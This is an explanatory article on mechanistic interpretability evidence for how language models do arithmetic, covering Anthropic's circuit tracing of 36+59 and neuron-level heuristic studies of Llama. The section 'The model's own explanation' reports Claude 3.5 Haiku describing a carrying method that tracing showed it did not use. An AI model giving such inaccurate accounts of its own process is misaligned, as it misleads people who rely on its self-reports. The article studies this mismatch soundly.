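# How language models compute arithmetic and multi-hop answers: the mechanistic evidence

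## What counts as evidence of how a model reached an answer

A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. Its developers design the training process, but nobody specifies how the model should add two numbers or recall the capital of a state, and in most cases nobody knows how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by recording and altering the network's internal activity. Arithmetic and "multi-hop" questions, which require combining two or more facts, suit this work because the right answer is beyond dispute and the steps that should lead to it are easy to name. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, counts addition among the relatively narrow behaviours for which researchers have found mechanisms, and calls the record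 for higher-level constructs fragmentary.

Suppose a model completes "47 + 25 =" with 72. It could have reached that answer by at least three routes, where a route is the internal computation that produced a particular answer. It may have memorized the sum, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, few enough for a network with billions of parameters to memorize them all. Or it may follow a rule that carries from the ones to the tens but never further, which works for 47 + 25 but fails for 386 + 147, where the tens also produce a carry. Or it may carry through every column, however long the numbers are. All three routes score 100 percent on a test of two-digit sums, so the score alone is not evidence of which one the model used.

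Networks with equal scores sometimes differ inside. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, examined 30 small networks that track whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy, but the smallest group of internal units that carried the odd-or-even value had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Using a different number of units is a smaller difference than using a different method. In a stronger example from the same study, two four-unit networks have identical output probabilities at the moment of response, although one has feedback loops and the other is a plain chain. Input-output trials cannot distinguish them, however many are run, but recordings from a single interior unit do so at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

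A model's general procedure can differ from the one taught in school. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model that learned to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

Specialists in educational testing call the missing information response-process evidence. It is evidence about whether test takers reach their answers by the process that people assume when they interpret the scores. For a language model, it consists of findings about how the model computed its answers, such as whether it worked out a carry to get 72.

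The main American testing standards first listed evidence of how examinees reach their answers as a separate source of validity evidence in 1999, according to Padilla and Benítez (2014) in *Validity evidence based on response processes*. They attribute this partly to concern about items that people can solve in unintended ways. Testers can question examinees about their strategies, or track eye movements and response times, but one review that Padilla and Benítez cite found such evidence in only 1.8 percent of validity papers. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, extends the requirement for this evidence to language models and recalls Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's posture. A score needs this kind of support when somebody reads it as a measure of a skill such as addition and expects that skill to hold up on other sums, but not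 when it is used only to record how often two-digit sums come out right.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in tokens (words, parts of words or single characters). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each model family splits text differently, and this causes more trouble for numbers than for words. Some tokenizers give every digit its own token. Llama 3's tokenizer groups up to three digits at a time from the left, so 47 is one token while 1234 becomes 123 followed by 4. The tokens in 1234 + 567 therefore do not line up by place value, and the model has to work out the columns some other way. Lin warns that arithmetic failures often result from such tokenization artifacts and are weak evidence about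 quantitative reasoning.

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and then refines that vector through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it, and nothing gets there except by addition. For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers that researchers still use as a laboratory animal, the final vector at a position is

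h₁₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

where h₀ is the starting vector, and aᵢ and mᵢ are what the two halves of layer i contribute. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out, this additive form is what lets researchers ask how much a single component contributed to the answer without having to interpret the whole network at once.

The a terms come from attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. In "47 + 25 =" the model produces its answer at the last position, the equals sign, so heads must bring information about both numbers there. The m terms come from the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works within one position. Each of its neurons fires on certain patterns in the residual stream and writes a fixed vector back, scaled by how strongly it fired. An output matrix then converts the residual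 stream after the last layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

A forward pass, one run of the network from input to next token, allows a limited number of sequential steps. GPT-2 small can perform at most 24, because each of its 12 layers has an attention step followed by an MLP step. Adding heads or neurons to a layer doesn't raise this limit, because they work in parallel. A result that first appears in layer 9 can be used only in layers 10 to 12, at the same token position or a later one. The limit matters for sums where a carry passes through many columns, and for questions where the model must find one fact before it can look up the next. Writing out intermediate steps loosens the limit, because each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer as input.

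### Seven methods on one sum

Suppose a model answers "47 + 25 =" with 72, and a researcher wants to know whether it worked out along the way that 7 + 5 produces a carry.

In **behavioural tests**, the researcher varies the prompt and looks for a pattern in the errors, without examining the model's internals. If the model gets every two-digit sum right but fails whenever a carry has to cross two columns, it is more likely to be using the one-carry rule than full column addition. But many routes predict the same errors, and some errors have nothing to do with the route. Lin describes a dispute over why models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked disks. One team attributed the failures to a basic limit on the models' reasoning, and a critic replied that limits on output length had caused some of them.

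**A probe** is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a quantity from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network during a run. To test for a carry, the researcher would run thousands of sums, record the residual stream at the equals sign after, say, layer 6, and train the probe to tell sums with a carry from sums without. High accuracy on new sums shows that the activations contain enough information to determine the carry, but not that the model computed it. If the activations encode both the digits 7 and 5, a sufficiently flexible probe can do the addition itself, so careful studies keep their probes simple and check how well the same probe learns arbitrary labels. Even simple probes are subject to the objection in *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) that probing reveals correlations, not causes.

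**The logit lens** needs no training. The researcher takes the residual stream after a middle layer and applies the model's last stage directly to it, skipping the layers in between. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as the model's tentative distribution over next tokens at that depth. On the toy prompt, "70" might rank first after layer 7 and "72" after layer 10, which would suggest that the model computes the answer's approximate size before its last digit. But a middle layer may hold information in a form that the last stage does not decode, so failing to find information this way is weak evidence that it is absent. The tuned lens, which *MicroLens* (2026) lists as a variant, addresses this by learning a separate correction for each layer. Both lenses translate activations into vocabulary items, which is a problem for studying arithmetic because no item obviously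 represents a carry.

**Activation patching** is an experiment that replaces an activation with its value from another prompt and checks whether the answer changes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes running a clean prompt and a counterfactual prompt, then rerunning the clean one with a single component's output taken from the counterfactual run. For example, the clean prompt could be "47 + 25 =" (72) and the counterfactual "47 + 21 =" (68), which has no carry. If patching an attention head changes the answer from 72 to 68, that head was bringing in the whole second number. If the answer becomes 62, the head was supplying the carry and little else, because 62 is the result of 47 + 25 without the carried ten. The choice of counterfactual determines what the experiment can detect; "47 + 26 =" would miss the carry because both sums have one. Patching can also put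 the network into a mixed state that no real prompt would produce.

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. If ablating one neuron makes the model fail at sums with a carry but not at others, the model needed that neuron for carrying. Researchers also run the test in reverse, ablating everything except a chosen subset of components, called a circuit. They then report the circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's performance remains. Both versions can mislead. Zeroing a component may disrupt later layers that need a normal value there but don't use the information it carries, and other components may compensate for the missing one, making an important component look dispensable.

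**Learned subspace swaps**, known as distributed alignment search, deal with a limitation of ordinary patching. A carry may have no neuron or head to itself and may lie along some slanted direction in the residual stream, mixed in with everything else at that position. The researcher therefore trains a rotation R of the vector, exchanges only the first k coordinates of the rotated vector between two runs, and rotates back:

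h_new = Rᵀ [first k coordinates of R·h_donor, remaining coordinates of R·h_base]

Training adjusts R until the swap has the effect the hypothesis predicts. With 47 + 25 as base and 47 + 21 as donor, the target is 62. The researcher then tests the same R on pairs not used in training. If the swap works on those too, R has located a small subspace that behaves as the carry should. But the optimizer may find a direction that forces the output to 62 even though the model does not normally use it. He and colleagues mention overly permissive matches between networks and causal hypotheses as a known problem in the field.

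**Attribution graphs** don't require a starting hypothesis about the carry. Single neurons, like attention heads, typically respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with 30 million learned features. A feature is a unit that is active on few inputs and often stands for something a person can recognize. For each prompt, the researchers computed which features influenced other features and the output, pruned the weak links, and grouped related features by hand. For "47 + 25 =", the graph might or might not show features for the last digits feeding a "carry" feature.

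However, the graph describes an approximate copy of the model. The copy includes error terms that nobody can interpret, and it reuses the original's attention patterns, so the graph doesn't explain why an attention head attended to particular tokens. Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by suppressing or injecting features in the real model. Some of these tests are weaker than they look, because holding activations fixed the way they do guarantees that certain internal effects will agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They say the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes.

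### Information that is present and information that is used

*PatchLens* sorts the internal methods into two groups. Observational methods, such as the logit lens, probes and reading attention patterns, examine the internal state to show what a model represents. Interventional methods, such as patching, ablation and subspace swaps, change that state to show what the model uses. An attribution graph falls between the two groups because its arrows show causal effects in a copy of the model, and whether those effects occur in the model itself is conjecture until someone tests them.

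A model's activations often contain much more information than it uses to reach an answer. A probe could probably tell from the activations for 47 that the number is odd, prime and below 50, but adding 25 to it requires at most some of this information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 built up a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence. To show that a model used a carry, a researcher has to change the carry and check that the answer changes as predicted. If removing the carry in 47 + 25 changes the model's answer from 72 to 62, that is strong evidence that the model used it. If the model instead answers 19 or produces an unrelated word, the result shows only that the intervention disrupted the model.

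Claims about what a model uses to reach an answer can be tested, at least when they are modest. He et al. registered 223 claims about seven language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 by intervention at a controlled error rate. Most were claims that some small set of components carries a given piece of information. It is harder to establish what those components compute and whether another set would have worked as well.

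### Answers with and without written steps

Most of the findings on arithmetic and multi-hop questions concern answers that a model produces in a single forward pass. This is what Lindsey and colleagues mean when they say that Claude 3.5 Haiku reasons "in its head", without a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Benchmarks in 2026 usually score models that do write out such steps. Such a model may write that 7 + 5 is 12 and that 1 carries, then use that text as input, so it doesn't have to keep the carry in the residual stream. The single-pass findings still apply to each small step, since the model still has to compute the 12. But they do not by themselves describe how the model combines the steps, or establish that the written steps determined the answer.

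## Adding 36 and 59: a rough estimate and an exact last digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95 in one forward pass, without writing out any steps. Two Anthropic papers from March 2025 trace how it does this: the study by Lindsey and colleagues and its companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). According to both, the model estimates the sum and, in parallel, computes its exact last digit, then combines the two results. Neither paper describes a step that carries a 1 into the tens column.

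### Reading a feature from 10,000 sums

An attribution graph is reliable only if its features are labelled correctly. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts on which it is active, but this easily goes wrong with numbers. Ameisen and colleagues at first took a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5", because of what came next in the sample texts. Automatic labelling has done worse. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model named the groups of features in about 200 addition graphs, using labels such as "plus signs" and "year digits" and almost none that described an arithmetic step.

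Two-digit addition allows a better check because there are few enough cases to try them all. The Anthropic researchers ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign. They plotted the results on a grid, with a on one axis and b on the other, and called it an operand plot.

The shape on the plot shows what the feature responds to. A feature for "the second number is near 60" appears as a straight band, because the first number makes no difference. A feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band, since 36 + 56, 46 + 46 and 56 + 36 all lie on one diagonal. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" appears as thin diagonal stripes ten apart. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" appears as a lattice of separate dots, because it depends on the last digit of each number and not just on their total. The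 plot completely describes the feature's behaviour on two-digit sums.

### Two pathways to 95

The rough pathway starts with features for "add something near 57". These feed a feature for "add something near 36 to something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92". The researchers assigned the labels by hand and they are approximate, which is why 59 can count as near 57.

On the exact pathway, a feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds an "add something ending in 9" feature. That feature and its counterpart for 6 activate an "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature, which feeds "the sum ends in 5". *Circuit Tracing* calls the feature for the pair a lookup-table feature because it acts like one entry in a memorized addition table. The paper also identifies a third path of intermediate precision. All three paths lead to a feature for sums ending in 95, and to the output.

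The estimate and the last digit together determine the sum if the estimate narrows it to ten consecutive whole numbers, because only one of them ends in 5. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. A wider range can leave two candidates. Between 85 and 99, both 85 and 95 end in 5, although a last digit from 0 to 4 would still identify a single number.

This also limits how rough the inputs can be. If the model represents each number to within 2, the sum is off by at most 4, which leaves nine possible sums, no two of which share a last digit. If it represents each number only to within 3, there are thirteen possible sums, and three of the ten last digits have two candidates each. In practice the model has no sharp cut-off. Its features raise the scores of the outputs that fit them, and a number at the edge of a wide range can score lower than one nearer the middle.

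This route produces the correct tens digit without a separate carry step. Adding the tens digits alone gives 3 + 5 = 8, so omitting the carry would give 85. The estimate of 88 to 97 rules out 85, and the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

Why should there be lookup features at all, when the model could have a feature that detects the sum directly? Ameisen and colleagues point to a constraint that follows from how neurons work. A neuron, or a learned feature, adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. For two numbers x and y, that total has the form

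p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

where u(x) is the contribution of the first number, v(y) that of the second, and c a constant. Suppose a feature is meant to be active whenever the sum is 5. It then needs p(1, 4) and p(2, 3) to be positive. But

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

since both sides contain the same four contributions. If the left side is positive, at least one term on the right must be positive too, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, which is wrong. The model therefore needs an intermediate step between the two numbers and any general property of their sum. Lookup features for particular pairs are one such step, and the weights connecting the features fit this reading: features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the feature for 6 + 9, the one for 7 + 8, and so on. The argument shows that some intermediate step must exist. It doesn't show that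 the step has to be a table of digit pairs.

### Suppressing one pathway at a time

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in the real model by setting each to the negative of its normal value. When they suppressed the features for the last digit of either number, the whole exact pathway weakened, including the lookup feature and the "sum ends in 5" feature, while the "sum is near 92" feature stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of the numbers weakened the estimate and left the exact pathway mostly intact. This is good evidence that the two pathways run separately.

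The model's wrong answers also support the division of labour between the rough estimate and the exact last digit. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, and with "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91. Both answers have the wrong last digit but remain in the nineties. The specific wrong digits are harder to explain. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9, so the model may have used the remaining 9 twice, but the same reasoning predicts 92 in the second case, not 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution about such numerology.

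Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 + 9 spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the later feature for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely.

### The same features in tables and citations

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where one period starts at minute 6 and earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. They also found it in a table of costs that rise by about $9,000 a row, where the figure after $26,880 begins with 35.

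In one case, the model has to predict the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995, but neither 1959 nor 1960 appears in the citation. The attribution graph contains five features also seen in the plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

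Here the researchers went beyond suppressing the lookup feature for 6 + 9 and replaced it with the one for 9 + 9, which changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the errors on 36 + 59, because the swap was expected to produce a particular wrong answer, and it did. The result also makes it unlikely that the model had just memorized the year for this volume. It is still unexplained how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition and which numbers to add.

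A sum can also be an intermediate step in a longer calculation. The model completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. In the graph for this prompt, the features for 4 + 5 push the model by default to output 9, which would be wrong here. When other features indicate that a multiplication is still to come, the 4 + 5 features also activate later features that use the 9 as an intermediate value. Lindsey and colleagues say the graph suggests a general strategy, in which the same lookup features do the basic sums and features for the type of expression determine how the result is used.

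### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for 36 + 59 in a conversation and then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9, which is the method taught at school. When the researchers traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same input, lookup and sum features as before.

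They attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two abilities in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add by training on text in which the right number came next. Nothing in either process would make the explanation match the computation.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives a stricter idea of what a genuine self-report would require. The report must describe the internal state correctly, and it must depend on that state, so that changing the state would change the report. This dependence must not run through text the model has already produced. Finally, the report must draw on a representation of the state itself. The account of 36 + 59 fails the first condition, at least in its carrying step. (The model does in effect look up 6 + 9.)

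A model's explanation of how it solved a problem can be correct without being evidence of the method it used. Anyone who knows school arithmetic and sees "36 + 59" and "95" on a page can write the carrying explanation without having done the sum. If another model did carry, and said so, its explanation could still come from textbooks. To count as evidence, the explanation would have to change when a researcher changed the model's method. A model's account of its method therefore needs independent support. This argument doesn't apply directly to steps a model writes before it answers.

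### Evidence from other models

These experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, and they do not establish how later Claude models add. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure, less clearly, in a small 18-layer research model. The best evidence from outside Anthropic comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, in which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answers the same 10,000 sums. They used the model's own neurons instead of learned features.

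For each possible last digit, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose contribution to the output distinguished sums with that digit from all others. They scored a neuron by the probability that it contributes more to a randomly chosen sum with the digit than to one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The best neurons scored between 0.94 and 1.00 for all ten digits. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest that these may track the approximate size of the sum instead. These findings fit the two pathways well, but they provide little evidence about lookup features because the search was for properties of the sum, not for pairs such as 6 and 9.

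*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same model, used an automatic procedure to sort the neurons into clusters. For 18 + 24, these included one for sums near 42 and some for even sums. Removing or doubling any one cluster left 42 as the model's top answer, though removing one of the even-sum clusters raised the probabilities of 41 and 43 to 2.8 and 1.5 percent. Llama may spread the work over so many heuristic neurons, each favouring answers that fit a simple pattern, that no single cluster determines the answer. The intervention was also milder than Anthropic's, which reversed the features' sign, so the two results are hard to compare.

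It is less certain whether lookup features are part of the computation. In a review of replications by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that the learned features can "shatter" a smooth internal structure. Other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers partly as positions on circles (Fourier features) and add by combining those positions. A method that looks for separate, rarely active features might turn such a structure into a long list of digit pairs. The swap from 1995 to 1998 shows that the features correspond to something the model uses, but not that the model stores it as a table.

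It is unclear whether open models carry. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that simple probes can read carries from the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct, but this shows only that the information is present. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether a Llama model uses a carry by swapping activations between pairs of sums. The swaps seemed to work at first, but in those pairs the carry always changed together with the tens digit of the answer, so the swaps had probably transferred the tens digit rather than the carry. With randomly chosen pairs, the test failed completely. This is expected if the model gets its tens digit from an estimate, though the carry could also be somewhere the test didn't reach. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) supports the second possibility, since it finds largely independent circuits for each digit position and suggests that separate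 mechanisms handle the carry.

Errors alone will not settle whether a model carries digits or combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studies models as they output a sum digit by digit, interprets a digit that is one too low as a lost carry. For 36 + 59, a lost carry would give 85, but so would an estimate that is ten too low.

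## Subtracting 68 from 226: many small rules in single neurons

Meta's Llama 3 8B completes "226 – 68 =" with 158 in one forward pass. Each of these numbers is a single token for the model, so it has to produce all three digits of the answer at once, and the subtraction involves borrowing in two columns. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced answers like this one to individual MLP neurons. They concluded that the model relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, rather than following a subtraction procedure or recalling the problem from its training data. In their account, each rule is built into a neuron and raises the scores of the answers that fit it.

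### Finding the circuit

Nikankin and colleagues studied four open models, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, without training them further on arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens: a number from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operators, a second number and the equals sign. The answer had to be a single token, which excluded negative results. To locate the circuit, the researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the circuit describes how the model produces correct answers. Llama 3 8B gets 96 percent of the subtractions right and the 70B version 99 percent, but GPT-J gets 9 percent and Pythia 4 percent, so for these two models the circuit covers only a small part of their behaviour.

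The researchers used activation patching on one attention head or MLP layer at a time, with a random other prompt, such as "21 + 17 =" (38), as the counterfactual. With P for probabilities before the patch and P* for those after it, they scored the effect as

E = ½ · { [P*(38) − P(38)] / P(38) + [P(158) − P*(158)] / P*(158) }

If the patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6, the two terms are 2 and 0.5, and the effect is 1.25.

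In Llama 3 8B, six attention heads are enough for subtraction, while multiplication needs 20. One head in layer 16 copies the first number to the equals sign, one in layer 15 copies the second, and one in layer 2 copies the operator. The MLPs in the later layers then produce the answer. A linear probe choosing among 1,000 candidate answers does well only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onward. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) used the logit lens to find a similar division of labour in GPT-NeoX-20B. Attention also brings in the numbers in that model, and for larger sums the correct result emerges only around layers 35 to 40 of 44.

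To check the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average values and measured its faithfulness:

F(c) = [NL(c) − NL(∅)] / [NL(M) − NL(∅)]

NL is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. The formula compares the circuit alone (c) with the whole model (M) and with a model in which every component is set to its average value (∅). F averaged 0.96 across the four operators.

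The average of 0.96 shows that the correct answer's score stays at or near the top, but not how often the circuit answers correctly. NL(M) is 1 on every prompt the model gets right, so F reaches 1 whenever the correct answer still ranks first. But if the correct answer, 158, scored 19 and a wrong answer, 159, scored 20, NL would still be 0.95.

The researchers then repeated the patching on single neurons. In the later layers, 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5 percent, were enough for high faithfulness. About 45 percent of the important neurons for each operator mattered for that operator alone, so they analysed the four operators separately, using 3,200 neurons for each (200 in each of 16 layers).

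### What the neurons respond to

They plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers, much as the Anthropic researchers later did for learned features. Many plots showed a pattern that a person can name, and they used these patterns to define five types of heuristic.

| Type | The rule concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | a number or result within an interval | differences from 150 to 180 |
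| Remainder | a number or result with a given remainder | differences divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | a number or result with certain digits | sums with 6 as the tens digit |
| Equal numbers | two identical numbers | 68 – 68, where the neuron favours 0 |
| Several results | a few unrelated quotients (division only) | 4, 5 and 7 |

A neuron with a *direct* heuristic responds to both numbers together and raises the scores of fitting answers. For example, one neuron in layer 31 is active when the sum is between about 240 and 300, and it raises the scores of 254, 255 and 253 the most. A neuron with an *indirect* heuristic responds to one of the numbers and often provides information for later neurons. One neuron in layer 16 is active when the first number in an addition is small, but it raises the scores of 922, 169 and 322 the most, and these have no obvious connection with the addition.

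An automatic procedure matches neurons to rules. If a rule fits k prompts, the procedure takes the k prompts on which the neuron is most active and checks how many of them fit the rule. For direct heuristics, it first weights the activity by how strongly the neuron promotes the correct answer. An overlap of at least 60 percent counts as a match, and a neuron can match several rules. Of the 3,200 neurons for each operator, 91 percent match at least one rule.

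The 60 percent threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would score about 50 percent on that rule. An unrelated neuron would score only a few percent on the rule for differences between 150 and 160. The 91 percent figure may therefore include weak matches as well as strong ones, and the experiments that remove neurons are better evidence that the rules matter.

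### How 158 comes out on top

The model first processes the numbers in "226 – 68 =" at their separate tokens. In the first layer, one neuron is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Attention heads copy this information to the equals sign, where heuristic neurons in later layers use it. Some of these neurons respond to 226 being even. One in layer 24 responds when the difference is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every number in that range, including the correct answer, 158.

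No single rule has to identify the answer. Suppose there were only four rules, and each added one point to every number that fits it:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | Tens digit 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 153 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 258 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 160 | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |

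Only 158 fits all four. The real model has far more rules, which overlap and add different amounts, but the principle is the same. This resembles how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit.

The labels describe when a neuron is active, but they don't explain how a neuron for differences between 150 and 180 detects them. Researchers disagree about whether such rules together amount to an algorithm, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) treats 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B as a shared addition module.

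### Removing the rules

In a first ablation experiment, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons of one heuristic at a time to zero, then tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points on the prompts that fit, and by less on the others.

The model still got most of these prompts right for two reasons. First, other rules support the same answer. Removing the range rule from the four-rule example would leave 158 tied with 258, but the full model has further rules that can separate them. Second, the neurons match their rules imperfectly. A neuron labelled "first number even" may be inactive for 226, in which case removing it makes no difference to this problem.

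In the second experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to remove separately for each prompt. For "226 – 68 =", they listed the heuristics that fit the two numbers and the answer 158, and removed the neurons that matched those heuristics best. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons, chosen at random from heuristics that didn't fit. Removing the matching neurons lowered accuracy much more in all four models. This is the strongest evidence for the account, because it shows that the heuristics can be used to predict which neurons matter for each problem. It doesn't establish that the labels fully describe those neurons, since a neuron that is active for 60 percent of the prompts its label covers may also be doing something else.

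### Failed prompts and earlier checkpoints

Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed prompts had more matching neurons on average, but these neurons added less in total to the score of the correct answer. So if the model answers by adding up rules, a shortage of matching rules does not explain the difference between the two groups.

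This difference was slight, and it explains less than it seems to. A model answers wrongly when another number scores higher than the correct answer, so pointing to weak support for the correct answer comes close to restating the failure. An explanation would also have to identify what raised the wrong number's score, or why the neurons were less active than usual.

Pythia seems to have relied on heuristics throughout the part of training that the researchers examined, rather than switching to or from another method. Its developers published copies of the model from many stages of training, so the researchers could test it every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest at which they considered its arithmetic good, to step 143,000. The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each stage, the ones that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristic neurons'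 total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, which makes it unlikely that a separate method worked early and then disappeared. But the fully trained Pythia gets only 30 percent of additions right, so its training history may not resemble that of a model that adds well.

### Circuits for single digits

A rule such as "the result is even" depends only on the last digit, so it could be part of a mechanism that works out each digit separately. *Modular Arithmetic* presents evidence for such mechanisms in Llama 3 8B and 70B and in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from another developer. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes one pair of digits in a column from other pairs, such as 7 + 1 in the ones column. They then swapped these neurons' activity between two sums. If the base is 347 + 231 (578) and the source is 261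 + 512 (773), swapping the activity of the ones-digit neurons should change the base's answer to 573.

The test used 200 pairs of three-digit problems, each preceded by one worked example. In Llama 3 8B, the expected number became the top answer in 51 percent of additions for the ones digit, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. The rates for subtraction were 49, 19.5 and 51 percent. The 70B model had lower rates, at most 20.5 percent for subtraction. These figures use whichever selection threshold worked best for each circuit, so they may be somewhat inflated.

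When a swap changes one digit and leaves the other two alone, the neurons involved must carry information specific to that digit. But these circuits are very large. In Llama 3 8B, the addition circuits include about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in each layer, compared with the 1.5 percent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. So the swaps show that the model handles the digits somewhat separately, but they don't isolate a small mechanism that does this.

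*Modular Arithmetic* suggests that heuristic neurons may be fragments of the digit circuits. In a small inspection of the highest-scoring neurons, one that responds to even results belonged to the ones circuit, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds circuit. This fits some of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, but not others. The neuron for multiples of 8 can't be a fragment of a circuit for one digit, because whether a three-digit number is divisible by 8 depends on all three digits.

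Borrowing is a bigger difficulty, because the main experiments left out every problem with a carry or a borrow, and "226 – 68 =" has two borrows. Working on each column separately gives 8 for the ones (6 – 8, wrapping around), 6 for the tens (2 – 6) and 2 for the hundreds, which makes 268 instead of 158. In a further test on additions with a carry, moving the ones-digit activity from 347 + 415 (762) into 347 + 231 mainly raised the probability of 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, rather than 582. Something outside the digit circuits must therefore adjust the columns. A range rule such as "between 150 and 180" would do this by excluding 268, but neither study tests that combination.

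Both accounts also depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with a token for each digit might give different results. Gemma 2 9B is one such model. It only has to produce the first digit of a three-digit answer in its first forward pass, and *Modular Arithmetic* found no ones-digit circuit in that pass.

### The same neurons in symbols, word problems and code

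Benchmarks rarely present a subtraction as a bare four-token expression. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models use the same neurons for a problem written as a bare expression, a short word problem or Python code. In all three formats, the model had to give the answer as the next token, without written steps. For each format and operator, they ranked neurons on 100 correctly solved prompts and kept another 100 for testing.

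The formats overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less further down the ranking. To test whether the shared neurons are enough, the researchers replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onward with their averages, leaving the attention heads and earlier layers intact. For addition and subtraction, circuits of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer were nearly as faithful as the full model. Removing only the shared neurons quickly lowered faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

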